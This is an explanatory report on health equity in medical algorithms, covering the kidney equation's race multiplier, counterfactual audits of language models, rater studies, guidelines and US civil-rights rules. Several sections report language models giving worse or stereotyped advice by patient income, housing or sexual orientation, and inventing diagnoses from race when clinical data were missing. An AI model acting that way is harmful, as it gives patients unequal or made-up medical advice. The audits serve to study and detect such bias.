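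A hospital can often avoid the trade-off by using different tests for different purposes. It can use the creatinine equation for routine checks and add cystatin C when a diagnosis or a drug depends on the result. A surgeon can judge fitness for an operation by other tests as well as lung function. Where one estimate has to serve every purpose, the size of the effects matters. The evidence so far suggests that removing the multiplier lets Black patients with kidney disease reach the transplant threshold up to two years earlier and barely changes their doses of diabetes drugs, which favours removing it. The case would be weaker if doctors began to withhold more important drugs because of low estimates, or if the new equation caused many missed diagnoses in other disadvantaged groups.

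### Accurate measurement or open priority?

Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers may want some parity in who receives kidneys, but they object to achieving it with an equation that underestimates Black patients' kidney function. Doctors use the same eGFR for all of a patient's other treatment decisions, so adjusting it to help with transplants could also lead to unnecessary treatment. An openly stated priority rule for transplants would affect only who receives kidneys, and it would let people see and debate who gains and who loses.

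One reply is that the old measurement was inaccurate. Near the transplant threshold, the multiplier made Black patients' eGFR about 5 points too high, and removing it brought the estimate closer to the truth. On this view, hospitals corrected an error rather than introducing one for the sake of equity. Coots and colleagues' objection is stronger for patients with a GFR above about 40, whose estimates became less accurate when hospitals dropped the multiplier.

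Another reply is that the task force had to recommend one equation for general use, and every available equation based on creatinine alone was wrong on average for at least one group. The task force openly considered the consequences for patients as one of six criteria. Choosing the error that does less harm to a group that already has more kidney failure is different from secretly falsifying a result, as long as doctors know which way the estimate is likely to be wrong.

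Defenders of the change can also doubt that the public would accept an explicit preference for Black patients, in which case insisting on one could leave the disparity in place. The waiting-time credit is evidence against this worry, since OPTN's board approved it unanimously, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. But the credit compensated individual patients for an error that hospitals could document. A general preference for Black candidates would be much harder to justify to a white patient who had waited just as long.

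The credit supports Coots and colleagues' view in cases where an institution can identify the people it disadvantaged. It had defined beneficiaries, did not change the measurement, and was followed by more transplants. It cannot help patients who have no record of the years they lost. Wider use of cystatin C would narrow the rest of the dispute by reducing the measurement error to be distributed among patients.

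## Experiments that vary only the patient's social description

Hospitals could delete the race multiplier from the kidney equations and compare the results, but a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has no such visible number to remove. It generates advice from patterns in large amounts of text, and some of those patterns may link a patient's race or income to the care it recommends. To test for such links, researchers give the model the same clinical case many times, change only the patient's social description, and compare the advice.

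### One infected foot, five descriptions

In an invented case, a 58-year-old with type 2 diabetes has had a red, swollen cut on one foot for three days, with a mild fever and normal blood pressure. Researchers ask a model whether to order a scan, admit the patient to hospital or arrange a mental health assessment. They run each version of the case 100 times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The table gives the number of runs in which the model recommended each step.

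| Words added to the case | Scan | Hospital admission | Mental health assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| None (repeated) | 44 | 17 | 3 |
| "Black" | 42 | 21 | 3 |
| "High income" | 62 | 19 | 2 |
| "Low income" | 22 | 22 | 4 |
| "Sleeps in a homeless shelter" | 41 | 45 | 30 |

The first two rows used identical prompts, so the difference between them gives a rough idea of the model's random variation. Adding "Black" changes the answers no more than repeating the question does. Mentioning income changes the number of scans by about 20 in either direction, and mentioning the shelter increases admissions and mental health assessments.

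Random variation in a model's answers can be large. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which six clinical models changed their recommended action in 2.5% to 23.7% of paired runs of the same prompt. Researchers who change a patient's sex and count how many answers change, but don't also rerun the original prompt, can easily mistake this random variation for bias.

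### When the label changed the advice

In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published one of the largest of these experiments in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, presenting each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an account by Mount Sinai, the New York health system behind the research. The models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for patients described as high-income, and more often recommended no further tests for those described as low-income.

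*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models more often sent patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. It puts the excess of mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients at roughly six- to sevenfold.

The income result is the clearest problem under the equity standard. The clinical details were the same, so there was no medical reason for low-income patients to get fewer tests. The other results are harder to classify because disadvantaged patients were offered more care. Faster treatment may help them, but an unnecessary invasive procedure exposes them to risk, and recommending a psychiatric assessment only because of a patient's sexual orientation means treating that orientation as a psychiatric symptom.

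In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 physician-validated emergency cases, using 32 labels describing the patient and an unlabelled control. GPT-5 was no better than the older GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended mental health screening in every case, so the clinical details made no difference to that recommendation. GPT-4o had recommended screening in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. GPT-5 also rated several marginalised groups as more urgent but recommended fewer advanced tests for them.

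Researchers have found similar effects in other models and settings. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models. One of them, Qwen, suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women as needing less pain medication. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) audited 25,380 dental X-ray assessments and report in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* that patient descriptions also changed the models' recommendations.

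In a frequently quoted review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reported demographic bias in 22 of 24 studies, but many of those studies did not involve medical advice. One examined recommendation letters, and another examined the adjectives that Spanish-language models associate with women and men. The review's search ended in July 2024, so the models ranged from BERT, which dates from 2018, to GPT-4, released in March 2023.

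The count is also uncertain. The review's summary table describes four studies, not two, as finding no significant bias or only minimal bias. The reviewers warn that researchers are less likely to publish negative results. The figure is good evidence that bias was easy to find in older models, but it is a poor guide to how often a current model gives a disadvantaged patient worse advice.

### Experiments that found no difference

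Pain treatment is a natural place to look for racial bias, because doctors in US emergency departments have been more likely to give opioids to white patients than to others. An early test found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 also treated patients differently by race and sex. In November 2026, Young and Matthews investigated the same question with 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. They ran some models with more than one setting, making 24 configurations in total.

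The patients were Black, white, Hispanic or Asian, and male or female. Some prompts stated these traits, while others gave only a name. Every configuration assessed six emergency cases, and 17 of them also assessed 50 cases written by a clinician. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. For the clinician-written cases, the data ruled out differences in pain ratings of more than about a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale.

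The evidence on opioids is weaker, because the data for those 50 cases could not exclude differences of up to about 16 percentage points in some comparisons of who was offered an opioid. Six results remained significant after a less strict correction within single configurations, and all of them involved higher pain ratings or more opioid offers for Black patients. For instance, DeepSeek with step-by-step reasoning on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men, which would be an advantage only if the patients needed the drug.

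One model in the study, Gemma 3, seemed to rate pain slightly higher for every other group than for white men. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker; it rated patients named Todd Walsh about the same as everyone else. If the researchers had used only one name per group, they might have reported a bias against white men.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report a second null result in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which tested whether a reversal seen in charitable aid also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. In the earlier charitable aid study, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and changed only the names. The reversal did not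 appear, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction.

The medical part of this result, however, rests on only 12 triage profiles, and its ranking test could reliably detect only shifts more than three times as large as the largest one in the aid study. A smaller penalty in triage rankings is therefore still possible.

The positive and null results conflict less than they appear to. The null experiments varied race and sex, while many of the largest effects in the Mount Sinai research involved income, housing or sexual orientation. Young and Matthews also cite a triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history caused harmful changes in priority but race, language and insurance did not. The tasks also differed, and rating pain leaves less room for stereotypes than deciding on psychiatric assessment. The evidence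 so far is stronger for bias linked to some social circumstances than for a general tendency to give Black patients less care.

### When different advice is right

All these experiments test horizontal equity, or equal treatment for equal need. They assume that the added words leave the patient's need unchanged. In the foot case, that assumption is reasonable for "Black" but not for "sleeps in a homeless shelter". Someone in a shelter may be unable to keep the wound clean, rest the foot or return in two days, so the increase in admissions from 20 to 45 might be appropriate. The increase in mental health assessments is harder to defend, because nothing in the case suggests a psychiatric problem.

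*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds phrases such as "Requires interpreter at triage" or "Uninsured" to a case and treats them as non-clinical information. That makes sense for triage, since needing an interpreter does not make an infection more urgent. It would make less sense for a treatment plan, because a patient who cannot understand the instructions needs an interpreter and an uninsured patient may need a cheaper drug.

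Vertical equity, or different treatment for different need, can require a model to change its advice to suit a patient's social circumstances. Suppose a model tells every patient with an infected foot to stay off work for a week and come back on Friday. It would pass the experiment because its advice is the same for everyone. But a patient who is paid by the day may be unable to follow advice that a patient with sick pay and a car can follow, so the gap in amputations between such patients could stay the same or grow.

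Identical advice can also narrow a gap if doctors currently treat patients unequally. In an emergency department study that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, although their pain scores were similar. Doctors who followed a model that ignored sex would treat the two groups more alike. The same null result can therefore be better or worse for equity, depending partly on the care the model would replace.

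### Who decides whether the answers should differ

Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Google, tried to deal with this problem in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024). They assembled EquityMedQA, a collection of 4,619 examples in seven datasets designed to provoke biased answers. Two of the datasets contain pairs of questions that differ only in a patient's identity or circumstances. For each pair, raters judge whether the ideal answers would differ, whether the model's answers differ, and whether the model's answers show bias.

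The raters also look for problems that changing the patient's label cannot reveal. A model's answer might include the fact that a group's cancers are often found late but omit the group's poor access to screening. That omission could be the same whoever the patient is. Other categories include stereotypes, information that is wrong for some groups, and failure to challenge a prejudiced assumption in the question.

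Pfohl and colleagues collected 17,099 ratings, mainly of answers from Med-PaLM 2, an older medical model from Google. Health equity experts reported bias in 12.6% of its answers to EquityMedQA and 3.0% of those to ordinary health questions. For one set of handwritten pairs, physicians reported bias in 12.7% and equity experts in 18.3%.

When raters thought the ideal answers to a pair of questions were the same, they reported more bias if the model's answers differed. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, the bias they reported was not clearly related to how similar the model's answers were. EquityMedQA therefore allows for the fact that fair advice sometimes has to vary, but it does not yet measure well whether a model varies its advice correctly. Pfohl and colleagues accept that this part of the method needs more work.

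Agreement between raters was limited. On a mixed set of 240 questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of ratings and equity experts in 22.0%. By majority vote within each group, members of the public reported bias more often than either. Within each group, one standard measure of agreement was modest and another was poor, though such measures can be low even when raters usually agree, particularly if bias is rare. Pfohl and colleagues add that people with different expertise and experience may reasonably disagree. A hospital using the test would still have to decide whether to call an answer biased when one rater objects or only when a majority does, and this choice considerably changes the result.

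The raters also missed clear errors. Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and white people, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts noticed. Most raters did not object when it recommended the old kidney equations, which include a race multiplier, over the newer ones. The reported rates of bias are therefore probably too low, at least for errors that require specialist knowledge to spot.

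Part of the disagreement may come from the standard. Pfohl and colleagues define health equity as the absence of "unfair, avoidable or remediable" differences in health, so applying it means judging what is fair. Braveman avoids that judgement by defining equity through comparisons between groups, but nobody can compare groups from a single written answer.

### From written cases to patients

A written case usually contains the facts a doctor needs, in the same order for every patient. Real records have gaps, and Zink and colleagues found that records are less reliable for people who struggle to afford care. Language models may fill such gaps with stereotypes. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes an experiment in which Siddharth Vohra asked models about medical images without supplying them. In 18% of cases, the models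 invented a diagnosis based on the patient's age, sex and race. When asked about the missing chest X-rays, GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for about 77% of young Black patients.

These two findings suggest a risk that standard experiments would miss. If a model relies more on race when clinical information is missing, and disadvantaged patients' records have more missing information, a model that is fair on complete cases could still be unfair in a hospital. A simple test would be to remove the same facts from every version of a case and check whether the differences between groups grow.

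Real records also indicate a patient's identity indirectly, through a name, an address or a note about an interpreter, and these cues suggest other things about the patient too. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), two models rated people with Hispanic names as foreign-born 70% and 100% of the time, compared with at most 10% for names associated with Black or white people. A difference in advice between names could therefore reflect assumptions about immigration as well as ethnicity.

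An explicit label has the opposite weakness, because it can reveal that the question is a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models identical profiles under four different names and later asked what the request was for. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the profiles also differed in quality. Models might behave more carefully when they recognise a test, but this result does not show that they do.

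Even realistic advice doesn't show how a patient's health would change, because a doctor may overrule it or the patient may be unable to follow it. The right advice can also be uncertain, as experts agreed on only 67% of the triage labels in *AgentFairBench*. Pfohl and colleagues say their method cannot establish how a model would affect people's health. That would require following patients after a hospital or the public starts using the model.

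Unequal access to better models could create a disparity even if each model treated all its users alike. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, argue that paid subscriptions give wealthier people more advanced tools, while those with the greatest health needs may have to use weaker ones. They do not measure how often this happens or whether it affects anyone's health.

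There is some evidence that a model's version affects its advice. In the pain experiment, a compressed copy of Gemma 3 running on the researchers' own computer recommended the high opioid dose for white men in 6% of responses, while a fuller version accessed through an online service did so in 31%. The software and prompt format also differed, so compression may not be the cause. If two clinics used different versions, each could give all its own patients equal advice, but patients at one clinic could still get different advice from patients at the other. To call that a health disparity, researchers would need to know which patients each clinic serves and which dose was better for them.

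## How experts, guidelines and laws use the standard

Physicians, equity experts and members of the public often disagreed about which of Med-PaLM 2's answers were biased. People who build, buy and regulate medical software disagree about more basic questions, including whether algorithmic bias happens in medicine at all. Agencies and professional bodies have still written health equity into their guidance, though their definitions differ. US civil rights policy, however, has moved away from judging a practice by its effects.

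### Do experts agree that bias is a problem?

*Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* (Aquino, Carter and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 72 people involved in developing, using or regulating medical AI, including 22 clinicians, 17 regulatory experts, 10 developers and 7 entrepreneurs. The Australia-based researchers recruited people through social media, newsletters and direct invitations, so the study shows the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

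Most participants, mainly clinicians and regulatory experts, thought bias was a real problem that could harm patients and deepen inequity. A small group, including developers, entrepreneurs and managers of screening programmes, denied this. Some of them said it was a problem in other industries or in the United States. Others argued that scans are objective and human bodies much alike, and one clinician said "a rib fracture is a rib fracture" whatever the patient's colour.

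The audits of chest X-ray software are strong evidence against that last argument, because several models missed disease more often in some groups. An X-ray may record every chest in the same way, but a model also learns from the labels people attach to the images. The claim that Australia has no such problem is harder to test with American data. Aquino and colleagues respond that Australians have unequal access to medical imaging, which makes biased training data likely there too.

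Another small group accepted that algorithms are biased but thought that the benefits outweighed the harm, or that doctors were no better. A screening manager pointed out that an algorithm's biases can at least be measured. Aquino and colleagues call this the "bias-apologist" view. The label is harsh, because it is reasonable to compare algorithms with doctors. If doctors miss more disease in poor patients than in rich ones, and software has a smaller gap, using the software could reduce the disparity.

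### Who should fix it, and with what data?

Some developers and entrepreneurs said they had no duty to act because the bias was unintentional. Others, mainly developers and data scientists, wanted action but thought it had to come from outside their field, since they could not make hospitals collect more representative data. A mixed group believed everyone involved shared the responsibility.

Aquino and colleagues agree with the mixed group. They use the philosopher Miranda Fricker's argument that people can be responsible for what they should have known and ought to be able to control, even when they are not to blame. This fits the equity standard, which also separates injustice from blame, but it does not settle how much a developer ought to control. Developers are clearly responsible for testing a model on each group, but including people who cannot afford a doctor in the training data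 may take a change in health policy.

Participants also differed over remedies. Clinicians, developers and researchers mostly proposed technical ones, such as validation tests and synthetic data. Regulatory and legal experts also proposed patient involvement, better representation of marginalised groups, and legal action. Some participants wanted developers to disclose any bias they could not remove. One clinician suggested describing a tool as good at reading chest X-rays "in Caucasian males over the age of 70", if those were the patients in the trial.

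The sharpest technical disagreement was over whether to use data on race, gender and other identities. A few participants, mostly researchers and developers, wanted to leave it out, and one argued that ethnic categories are human inventions with no scientific basis. Others wanted to include it to make models more accurate and to find out whom the health system was failing to reach. A regulatory expert warned that collecting more data on a group can expose it to more surveillance. Many were unsure, including an expert with ten ethnic backgrounds who asked which one to record.

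A hospital can keep race out of a model's inputs and still record it for audits, which resolves part of this dispute. If it records no social characteristics at all, nobody can measure disparities like the one in the care-management software.

Aquino and colleagues concede that participants understood "bias" in different ways, so some of the disagreement may be about words. The Health AI Partnership, a group of US health organisations and their partners, interviewed 89 people, including 13 specialists in AI ethics and bias, and found a disagreement that is harder to explain this way. Kim and colleagues describe a consensus among healthcare leaders that AI should be free of bias, but report that no consensus emerged on how best to assess a product's effect on health inequities.

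Only three of the 72 participants in the Australian study were consumer representatives, and patients' views could differ from those of professionals. *Revisiting Technical Bias Mitigation Strategies* (Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk, 2024) cites research suggesting that patients may prefer software that ignores race and gender, while clinicians may consider the same information necessary for an accurate diagnosis. The paper adds that people's judgments of fairness vary with age, education and knowledge of AI. A hospital that consults only its doctors could therefore adopt a race-aware model that many of its patients would reject. If it followed its patients' preference instead, its predictions could be less accurate for some of them.

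### Four definitions of the goal

Official definitions of health equity differ in ways that matter to developers. The WHO and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) define it by comparing groups. *Considerations for addressing bias in artificial intelligence for health equity* (Abràmoff, Tarver and colleagues, 2023) reports the HHS definition. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, instead describes a goal for everyone, and *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* (Crigger, Reinbold and colleagues, 2022) applies that goal to AI. HEAAL, the framework for hospitals by Kim and colleagues, also sets a goal for everyone.

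| Body | Definition or goal, in brief | What a developer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | No unfair, avoidable or remediable differences between groups, however people define the groups | Any gap between groups is fair, or nobody could prevent or repair it |
| HHS | No avoidable differences in health status or outcomes between socioeconomic, demographic or geographic groups | Nobody could avoid any remaining gap in illness, disability or death |
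| AMA | Everyone has the power to achieve optimal health, in systems that are equitable and create no harm | The product helps people towards their best possible health and harms nobody |
| HEAAL | Optimal health for all, regardless of race, disability, income, language and other factors | Every patient can get the full benefit, whatever group they belong to |

None of the four definitions keeps Braveman's condition that the group in worse health must also be socially disadvantaged. The WHO's comes closest because it refers to "dimensions of inequality", but it does not require the disadvantaged group to be the one in worse health. Braveman's condition matters for the detector that missed more fractures in white patients, the advantaged group. Under the HHS wording, the extra misses would be an inequity if they left white patients in avoidably worse health. Under the WHO wording, someone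 might also have to decide whether the difference was unfair, a judgment Braveman designed her definition to avoid.

Replacing the comparison with optimal health for all has a larger effect. Suppose an upgrade to the diabetes clinic's original score raises the number of future cases it finds from 60 to 90 in the wealthy district and from 60 to 80 in the poor one. If the prevention programme stops half of the cases it reaches, the number of people who develop diabetes falls from 70 to 55 in the wealthy district and from 120 to 110 in the poor one. Both districts are closer to optimal health, but the gap between them grows from 50 to 55. A developer working towards optimal health for all could report progress, while one who had to remove avoidable gaps would need to explain why the score could not find more cases in the poor district.

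The optimal-health wording has an advantage over a bare comparison because it does not support levelling down. Making the score worse for the wealthy district would move nobody closer to optimal health. But no product will ever bring everyone to optimal health, so a developer cannot use the wording to decide when a result is good enough or whom to help first.

Both organisations' definitions leave out most of what they expect of developers in practice, including comparisons between groups of patients. The AMA's code of ethics, as Crigger and colleagues describe it, requires that systems for influencing care not disadvantage identifiable groups of patients or worsen existing disparities. Crigger and colleagues also want developers to consider equity when they recruit the team, frame the problem, choose the data and evaluate the result. Under HEAAL, hospitals should compare advantaged and disadvantaged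 patients at almost every stage.

### What guidelines recommend

Most writing on AI and health equity does not define health equity. *Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity* (Efird, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 166 articles published between 2018 and January 2025. Only 22 (13%) defined health equity, most often in terms modelled on the WHO's definition. About 70% came from the United States, and 64% were commentaries, editorials or opinion pieces.

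The recommendations Efird and colleagues collected are mostly about process. Developers should involve diverse groups of people and train models on representative data, hospitals should write policies to prevent harm, and health workers should learn the limits of the tools. Some articles also recommend race-conscious algorithms, which goes against the recent trend in US medicine.

Just under 30% of the articles included a figure, framework or chart to guide fair use, but the reviewers did not separately count articles that offered a measurable test. None of the main strategies they list specifies a statistic or a limit that a product could fail to meet. For example, "Use representative data" is sensible advice, but the diabetes clinic would still not know how many patients from the poor district would be enough, or what to do if the score still misses more of them.

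Abràmoff and colleagues, some of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, discuss a more specific measure called population-achieved sensitivity. It is the share of all cases in a population that a test finds, where the total includes cases among people who never take the test. If a test detects 90% of cases among those who take it, but only half of the people with the disease take it, it finds 45% of all cases. Two groups could have the same 90% sensitivity but very different population-achieved sensitivity if they take the test at different rates. The measure addresses the complaint that error rates leave out people who never reach a clinic, although researchers would need a separate estimate of how many of those people are ill.

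Guidelines also tend to insist on human involvement, and many articles in the review hold that contact between patient and clinician must always accompany AI. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that some approved software, including software for diabetic eye examinations, already makes clinical decisions without human oversight. In a poor area with no eye specialist, patients may go unexamined without such software. A strict rule against automatic decisions could leave a disadvantaged group worse off, unless it allowed a clinician to take over after the software found a problem.

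### Five principles for the United States

A more detailed set of recommendations came from a panel that two US health research agencies convened after a letter from Congress in 2020. The panel heard from experts at a two-day public meeting and collected comments from patients and communities. It published its conclusions in 2023 as Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues, in *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*. The five principles apply from the choice of a problem to the withdrawal of the algorithm:

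1. Promote equity in health and health care at every stage.
2. Make algorithms and their use transparent and explainable.
3. Engage patients and communities throughout, and earn their trust.
4. Identify fairness problems and trade-offs explicitly.
5. Hold people and organisations accountable for fair outcomes.

Several of the demands under these headings go further than most guidance. Patients should be told when an algorithm influences their care, how well it works for people like them, and about any chance to opt out. Hospitals should keep an inventory of their algorithms, and nobody should deploy one before testing it on the population it will affect. Organisations should stop using unfair algorithms, and people harmed by them should receive redress.

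The panel quotes three definitions of equity without choosing one: the WHO's, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's "fair and just opportunity", and one based on the highest level of health for all people. It also does not settle on one statistical test for bias. Chin and colleagues call an algorithm unbiased if patients with the same score have the same basic needs, the test that revealed bias in the care-management software. But they also suggest checking whether groups receive positive results equally often and have equal error rates, and these tests generally conflict when one group has more disease.

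Chin and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and ask developers to explain their trade-offs openly, but they do not say which value should prevail. Openness would still have helped in the kidney case, where the race multiplier affected patients for years without most of them knowing. It helps less when everyone knows about the trade-off but disagrees over it, as when places in a prevention programme are scarce.

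### How a hospital would apply HEAAL

HEAAL turns similar principles into a procedure, with 37 steps for software that already exists and 34 for a new product. The steps follow eight decisions that a hospital makes when it adopts a tool:

- **Baseline (decisions 1 and 2).** Staff look for known inequities in published research, ask clinicians and patient representatives about them, and check the hospital's own records. They then list the inequities and the disadvantaged groups.
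- **Objective (decision 3).** The hospital states what it wants to happen to those inequities, chooses fairness measures that suit the objective and records its reasons.
- **Design and testing (decisions 4 and 5).** Users and disadvantaged patients help to design how the tool will fit into care. Data scientists compare its performance across groups on old records, and then on new patients in a "silent trial", in which nobody acts on the results.
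- **Launch (decision 6).** The hospital explains the tool, its possible biases and the existing inequities to staff and patients, and collects their comments.
- **Monitoring (decisions 7 and 8).** The hospital tracks the inequities. If they do not change as planned, it updates the tool or withdraws it.

The invented diabetes clinic has already run a silent trial. Its baseline would be the gap between the districts of 50 new cases per 1,000 people. Its objective might be to narrow that gap to 35, which a repaired score and an equally effective programme could achieve. If the clinic stated this target in advance, it could not declare success just because the error rates had become equal.

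The procedure falls short of the equity standard in two ways. A hospital can pass by choosing only to keep an inequity at its present level, even if it could plausibly do better. Withdrawal can also be the wrong response to a missed objective. The clinic's original score could prevent diabetes in both districts without narrowing the gap, so the clinic should try to repair the score before withdrawing it.

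Kim and colleagues worry that hospitals could use HEAAL as a "rubber stamp", to advertise a commitment to equity while changing little. A hospital could, for example, choose a convenient group of patients or report only favourable results. Kim and colleagues propose independent registries like those for clinical trials, where hospitals would record their plans in advance and report on each step. Such a registry would make selective reporting easier to detect, but a hospital could still register an objective that is easy to meet.

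Cost may be a greater obstacle. Each hospital has to assess a product itself, even if another hospital has already done so, because patients, staff and working practices differ. Kim and colleagues expect that hospitals will need substantial support to apply the whole framework to every tool, and that some may avoid AI altogether, including products that would have improved equity. Hospitals in poor areas are likely to find the work hardest to afford. Kim and colleagues suggest paying more for products with evidence of advancing equity. They tested the framework on a model for detecting sepsis in children that Duke Health had built in-house, so the framework's value for purchased software, which most hospitals use, is less certain.

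### The US rule on decision support tools

Guidelines are voluntary, but US hospitals that receive federal money must follow civil rights law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (2010) prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. In 2024 HHS issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers tools for screening, predicting risk, diagnosis, planning treatment and allocating resources, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024).

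CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, a February 2026 copy of the regulation, contains a general ban on discrimination through such tools. It also requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex or another protected characteristic. They must then reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. HHS did not require any particular method. The law firm McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains that HHS also rejected requests to make developers share liability, so the duty falls on the hospital, clinic or insurer that uses the tool.

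The duty to search would not cover every problem that matters under the equity standard. A hospital would not have had to look for the care-management software, because none of its inputs measured race. The general ban would still apply to such software, but someone would first have to notice the pattern. Income is also not a protected characteristic, so a gap between the diabetes clinic's rich and poor districts could be unlawful only if it also tracked race or another protected characteristic.

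Organisations had to comply with the duties on decision support tools by 1 May 2025. Shortly before that date, the American College of Radiology warned that changing priorities, a reorganisation of HHS and the removal of online guidance had made future enforcement less clear. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but HHS (2026) says the decision concerned gender identity, so the duties on decision support tools appear to remain in force.

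HHS also sets requirements for predictive tools in the health record software it certifies. These requirements took effect at the end of 2024. In October 2026, HHS eased the certification programme but did not make the sweeping overhaul it had first proposed, according to Landi (2026), *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*.

### The retreat from disparate impact

Disparate impact is harm to a protected group from a practice that appears neutral, whether or not anyone intended the harm. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 treated such effects as possible discrimination by race, colour or national origin. These regulations were the part of US law closest to the equity standard, because they could make a harmful algorithm unlawful without proof of discriminatory intent.

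Federal policy has since reversed. Chin and colleagues could cite a Biden administration order directing agencies to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination. In 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations that December, and HHS did the same in July 2026, effective immediately.

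LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that HHS removed the ban on methods with discriminatory effects. HHS also deleted a duty for organisations to overcome the effects of their own past discrimination, and a provision that let them consider race in order to reach groups they were serving inadequately. The US Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that individuals could not bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI themselves. With federal enforcement gone too, people with such claims in effect have no recourse under that law.

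The July change applies only to Title VI and does not amend the rule on decision support tools. But Section 1557 takes its protection against racial discrimination from Title VI, so hospitals may now argue that neither law covers unintended effects.

HHS gives two main reasons for the change. It argues that the old regulations went beyond Title VI, which it reads as forbidding only intentional discrimination, and that they encouraged organisations to balance racial statistics to avoid investigation. The head of its civil rights office said that laws like Title VI "protect Americans as individuals". The department will still treat statistical disparities as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

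The worry about balancing statistics has some support from medicine. Equal screening rates can harm patients in several groups, as the lung cancer example showed, and a hospital that feared an investigation might choose equal figures over the best care. But disparate-impact rules did not require equal figures, and a hospital could generally defend a practice by showing a good reason for it.

Supporters of the old rules reply that discrimination is often unintentional. In *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*, a response to the earlier change by the National Health Law Program, a US advocacy group, a lawyer says that these protections let communities challenge barriers that appear neutral. The argument is especially strong for algorithms. The makers of the care-management software apparently did not intend to disadvantage Black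 patients, so a test of intent would probably not cover the harm. It might cover a hospital that learned of the problem and kept using the software, but the hospital's reasons would be difficult to prove.

### Why an inequity can be lawful

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers. It will require developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to examine their data for biases that could endanger health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against them. But the Act makes discrimination the legal wrong and does not require anyone to close gaps in health.

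Unlawful discrimination and health inequity only partly overlap. Discrimination law also protects people in advantaged groups, so the white patients with missed fractures could complain if the detector had used race in a way that harmed them. Braveman's definition excludes these patients but covers worse care for poor patients, which US law may permit.

The two tests also require different evidence. An evaluator can report a disparity before anyone knows its cause, while a legal case must connect the harm to a particular organisation's conduct. A patient claiming for medical injury must prove an actual injury as well as a biased algorithm, according to a legal commentary cited by Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk. It can also be hard to prove that a doctor should have known the algorithm's output was unreliable for that patient.

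A remedy for an inequity can be unlawful. If a hospital lowered its risk threshold only for Black patients, it might narrow a gap in untreated disease, but a white patient with the same predicted risk could claim discrimination. Replacing a poor prediction target would usually carry less legal risk, because the hospital would apply the same rule to everyone. The choice matters most when the hospital cannot repair the model and must decide whether to use race openly, which some people also reject on moral grounds.
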